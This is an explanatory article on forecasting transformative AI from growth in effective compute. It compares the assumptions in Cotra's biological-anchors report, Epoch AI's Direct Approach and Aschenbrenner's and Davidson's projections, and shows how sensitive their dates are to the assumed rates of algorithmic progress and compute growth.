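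A yearly gain that keeps rising for several years while staff and compute grow no faster than before would be evidence of a lasting acceleration. The rise should appear at several scales of training and on a broad range of tasks. Gains limited to a few benchmarks, or to code that is easy to test, could equally reflect a temporary jump.

Companies could also test the causes directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in place of human labor, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling staff or compute alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, AI researchers could not easily make up for slower growth in research compute.

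## How much does the assumed rate change a forecast?

The assumed efficiency rate greatly affects how much effective compute a forecast gives for a particular year, but has much less effect on when the forecast reaches a particular amount. Over five years, the interval in Ho and colleagues' preprint, 1.8x to 6.3x per year, gives an efficiency multiplier from about 18 to about 10,000. But switching from one end of the interval to the other changes the date when effective compute will have grown 5,000-fold, the rise from GPT-4 to 1e29 FLOP, by only about a year and a half.

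### Levels and dates

These calculations assume that physical compute grows 4.2x per year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency multiplier after five years (arithmetic) | Growth in effective compute after five years (arithmetic) | Years to grow 5,000-fold (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 18 | 24,000x | 4.2 |
| 2.5x | 98 | 130,000x | 3.6 |
| 6.3x | 10,000 | 13 million x | 2.6 |

(The top and bottom rows use the unrounded doubling times of 14.3 and 4.5 months.)

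The time needed to reach a fixed target is inversely proportional to the combined growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. The fastest case in the table grows by 1.43 orders of magnitude per year and the slowest by 0.88, so the slowest takes 1.6 times as long. But after five years, the two cases have gained 7.1 and 4.4 orders of magnitude, so their effective compute differs by a factor of more than 500.

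The forecast date varies less than it otherwise would because every row assumes the same growth in physical compute. If the largest training run stopped growing, better methods alone would take between 4.6 and 14.6 years to supply a 5,000-fold rise. The gap also widens for more distant targets. With physical compute still growing, a rise of twelve orders of magnitude would take 8.4 years in the fastest case and 13.7 in the slowest.

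An error in a yearly rate also compounds, unlike most errors in a rough estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an online essay from 2026, describes the usual case as a random walk on a log scale. If an estimate multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But a growth rate that is too low by a factor of two is too low every year, so after five years the forecast is 32 times too low.

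### The biological-anchors report

The best-known example of such an error is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a brain-like system, whereas earlier forecasters had compared computers with the number of operations the brain performs per second. She also converted algorithmic progress into an equivalent increase in training compute, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes.

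Cotra's model compares required compute with available compute. Required compute starts as the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and falls as methods improve. Available compute is the most that any developer would spend on a training run, multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of Cotra's estimates of required compute that a developer could afford by then. Dividing required compute by the efficiency multiplier has the same effect as multiplying available compute by it, so the model uses the usual projection formula in another form.

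Cotra estimated the requirement using six hypotheses based on the brain or its evolution. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how much experience the network needs before it is possible to determine whether a change has improved its performance. Epoch AI describes this "effective horizon length" as one of the biggest uncertainties in Cotra's report.

| Anchor | Basis | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Halving time | Largest possible saving |
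|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 15% | 1e31 | 3 years | 100x |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3e33 | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon | feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 | 2 years | 1,000x |
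| Long horizon | feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 1e38 | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 | 2 years | 100,000x |

(The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Epoch AI's summary gives medians for three of the anchors that differ from these by a factor of three to ten.)

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Her model gave a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

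Even the shortest halving time in the table, two years, corresponds to a gain of only 1.41x per year. Over five years, that gain reduces the compute needed by a factor of 5.7, compared with 98 at 2.5x per year. Over the same period, halving times of three and 3.5 years reduce it by factors of 3.2 and 2.7.

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, which would have given a factor of about 13. She chose slower rates because researchers can tune their methods directly for a narrow image test, but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. The 17-fold shortfall from 2.5x per year is therefore the product of about 2.4x from her adjustment and 7.3x from the slow rate in her source. She acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

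### Was one parameter to blame?

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) asks why Cotra's forecast, despite its good premises, now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander thinks Cotra was right that AI would keep improving predictably with effective compute, and close to right about spending and chip prices. He mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, which he gives as 30% per year, against a measured 200% (3x). By his account, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6x per year, but it grew 10.7x. He concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

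Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows 2.3x to 2.6x per year after 2025, even slower than Alexander's 3.6x, and her rate of algorithmic progress is only one of the reasons. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4. But she assumed that physical compute would then grow only 1.9x per year, less than half the earlier trend of 4.2x.

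Her model also capped the total saving from better methods. The effect of the cap is easiest to see for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight. The next table starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in July 2025 and asks when the largest run would meet that anchor's requirement:

| Physical growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Date without a cap (arithmetic) | Date with Cotra's 1,000x cap (arithmetic) |
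|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 1.41x | 2042 | 2043 |
| 1.9x | 2.5x | 2034 | 2043 |
| 4.2x | 1.41x | 2034 | 2034 |
| 4.2x | 2.5x | 2031 | 2033 |

Raising the efficiency gain to 2.5x per year brings the date forward by eight years if there is no cap, which supports Alexander. With the cap, the date stays at 2043 because physical compute isn't high enough until then, even though better methods reach the 1,000x limit in about 2028 instead of 2040. Faster physical growth brings the date forward with or without the cap, although growth of 4.2x per year is unlikely to last until 2034.

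Alexander also cites a recalculation of a related model by Tom Davidson, which gives a date of 2030 with newer inputs. The recalculation seems to be *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post. In it, raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to 12x per year moves the date of full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change comes from a lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation.

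*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra's whole method was at fault. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms. The essay takes this as a sign that the process for choosing anchors was detached from reality, so averaging the results couldn't fix them. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-like system with a horizon of hours to days, the forecast barely changes. That answers the complaint about nematodes, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is sound.

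David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this partly on comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. At Cotra's two-year halving time, 20 years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1,000. If the requirement isn't really tied to 2020 methods, nobody can tell how much progress to count from that date.

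Another dispute is over how much reasoning models affect the forecast. MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a new approach to AI would overtake any forecast of this kind. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says this happened when developers found they could improve results by giving models more compute while they answer. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to matter much in a forecast that spans about twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the critique agreed, estimating that the technique gave about two years of progress at little expense before its running costs became a problem. Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold compute saving, or one order of magnitude, also supports Alexander's view.

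Cotra could have warned of the danger without knowing the right rate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra's model for using single values for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time. This made the spread of forecast dates too narrow. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

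### Two later forecasts

Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model uses ranges. It is called the Direct Approach because it estimates the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of from the brain. Epoch AI took its baseline efficiency gain of 2.5x per year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6x, from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of computer vision. It then multiplied the baseline by a factor for how much faster or slower progress might be in potentially transformative models than in computer vision.

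The published equations multiply the annual gain, measured in orders of magnitude, by a factor with a median of about 0.66, which lowers the central rate from 2.5x to 1.8x per year. A forecast that cites 2.5x may therefore use a slower rate. The equations also list an older baseline of 0.55 orders of magnitude per year, which would give 2.3x after the same adjustment. Over five years, the two adjusted rates produce multipliers of 21 and 67. The reference date is unclear and could be either 2022 or 2023.

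The forecast's compute inputs have held up well so far. It started with a $61 million training run in 2023 and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, and assumed that spending would grow between about 2.5x and 3.5x per year. These figures implied that the largest run of 2025 would cost between $370 million and $730 million. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million. Grok 4 got about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, 2.5 times the forecast's starting figure. The forecast's median date for transformative AI was 2029, but its 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2084.

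Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) reached a more confident conclusion with a simpler calculation. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2x, per year. He projected both forward four years from GPT-4, to the end of 2027.

He cited Erdil and Besiroglu's results as showing efficiency gains of roughly 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, although their central estimate is 0.4. Over four years, that rounding raises the multiplier from 39 to 100. His stated trends give a total of four orders of magnitude over four years, but his best guess was about five, within a range of three to six. He considered a 100-fold increase in physical compute very likely and a 1,000-fold increase plausible, so a total of five requires either the larger increase or unusually fast algorithmic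 progress.

Physical compute was somewhat ahead of his trend by mid-2025. Growth of half an order of magnitude per year from GPT-4's release gives about 3e26 FLOP in July 2025, and Grok 4 used an estimated 5e26. From there, the compute used in the largest training run needs to grow only 1.8x per year to reach 100 times GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Reaching 1,000 times would require about 4.5x per year, slightly faster than the earlier trend of 4.2x.

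| Forecast | Efficiency gain per year | Reference date | Compute input for 2025 | Later estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.2x–1.4x | 2020 | $1 billion | $490 million |
| Direct Approach | 1.8x–2.3x after adjustment | 2022 or 2023 | $370–730 million (arithmetic) | $490 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 3.2x | GPT-4 | 3e26 FLOP (arithmetic) | 5e26 FLOP |

All three forecasts came within a factor of about two of the largest known training run of 2025, measured in dollars or FLOP. Their conclusions differ widely, mainly because of different assumptions about how fast effective compute would grow after that and how much of it advanced AI would need.

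### From effective compute to capability

Effective compute predicts a model's performance on the kind of measurement used to define the efficiency multiplier, usually text prediction. Forecasting when AI will do scientific research or replace office workers also requires an assumption about how much effective compute each would take.

The Direct Approach derives its requirement from a model's avoidable loss, L − E, which measures how far the model's text differs statistically from human text. The smaller the gap, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. Epoch AI assumed that AI would probably be transformative once a human judge needed to read about a scientific paper's length of text, or many times that, to tell its work from an expert's. The 80% interval for this length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

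The model also has to account for how much slower human judges are than a perfect statistical one. Epoch AI's staff guessed that people need about 53 times as many tokens, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. The acceptable gap differs by a factor of 29 between those two percentiles. Under the model's scaling law, the avoidable loss falls only as about C^(−0.15), so a 29-fold change in the gap corresponds to more than nine orders of magnitude in compute. At 2.5x per year, algorithmic progress would take about 24 years to supply that much.

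Epoch AI then lowered the requirement, reasoning that imitating human text is probably not the route to transformative AI that needs the least compute. It multiplied each estimate's distance from 1e25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. An original requirement of 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30, a 100-fold reduction equal to about five years of efficiency gains at 2.5x per year.

Davidson's model links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. He estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. *Takeoff speeds update* later estimated that systems from late 2024, at roughly 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP and, by itself, moved the date from 2040 to 2032. It had a larger effect than a nearly fivefold correction to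 the growth rate, even though the post admits that the 2.5% judgment is hard to ground in evidence. Both changes together give late 2028, though the post's overall estimate is around 2030.

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute had grown 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and compared the improvement to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that another increase of that size could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. Even an accurate compute estimate wouldn't validate this analogy, because equal steps in school age don't necessarily correspond to equal increases in compute.

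He also left out gains from what he called "unhobbling", techniques that get more from a model after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning and access to software tools. On a set of tasks from METR, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released after post-training succeeded 20% of the time. By 2024, better post-training and tools had raised this to nearly 40%. The pre-training compute was the same throughout, so a forecaster who predicted it exactly could still have badly underestimated what the model could do.

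A forecast can also be too high. Aschenbrenner warned that developers were running out of internet text, and cited research in which training on the same data more than about 16 times added almost nothing. When fresh data runs short, a run can use more FLOP without producing a correspondingly better model. But the calculated effective compute will still rise if the efficiency multiplier comes from experiments with plenty of fresh data.

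Faster growth makes a forecast less sensitive to errors in the compute requirement. At 10.5x per year, a requirement that is ten times too high delays the predicted date by about one year, compared with 2.4 to 2.8 years at Cotra's growth rates. But an uncertainty of nine orders of magnitude, like the one from the Direct Approach's human judges, still means about nine years of uncertainty at the faster rate.
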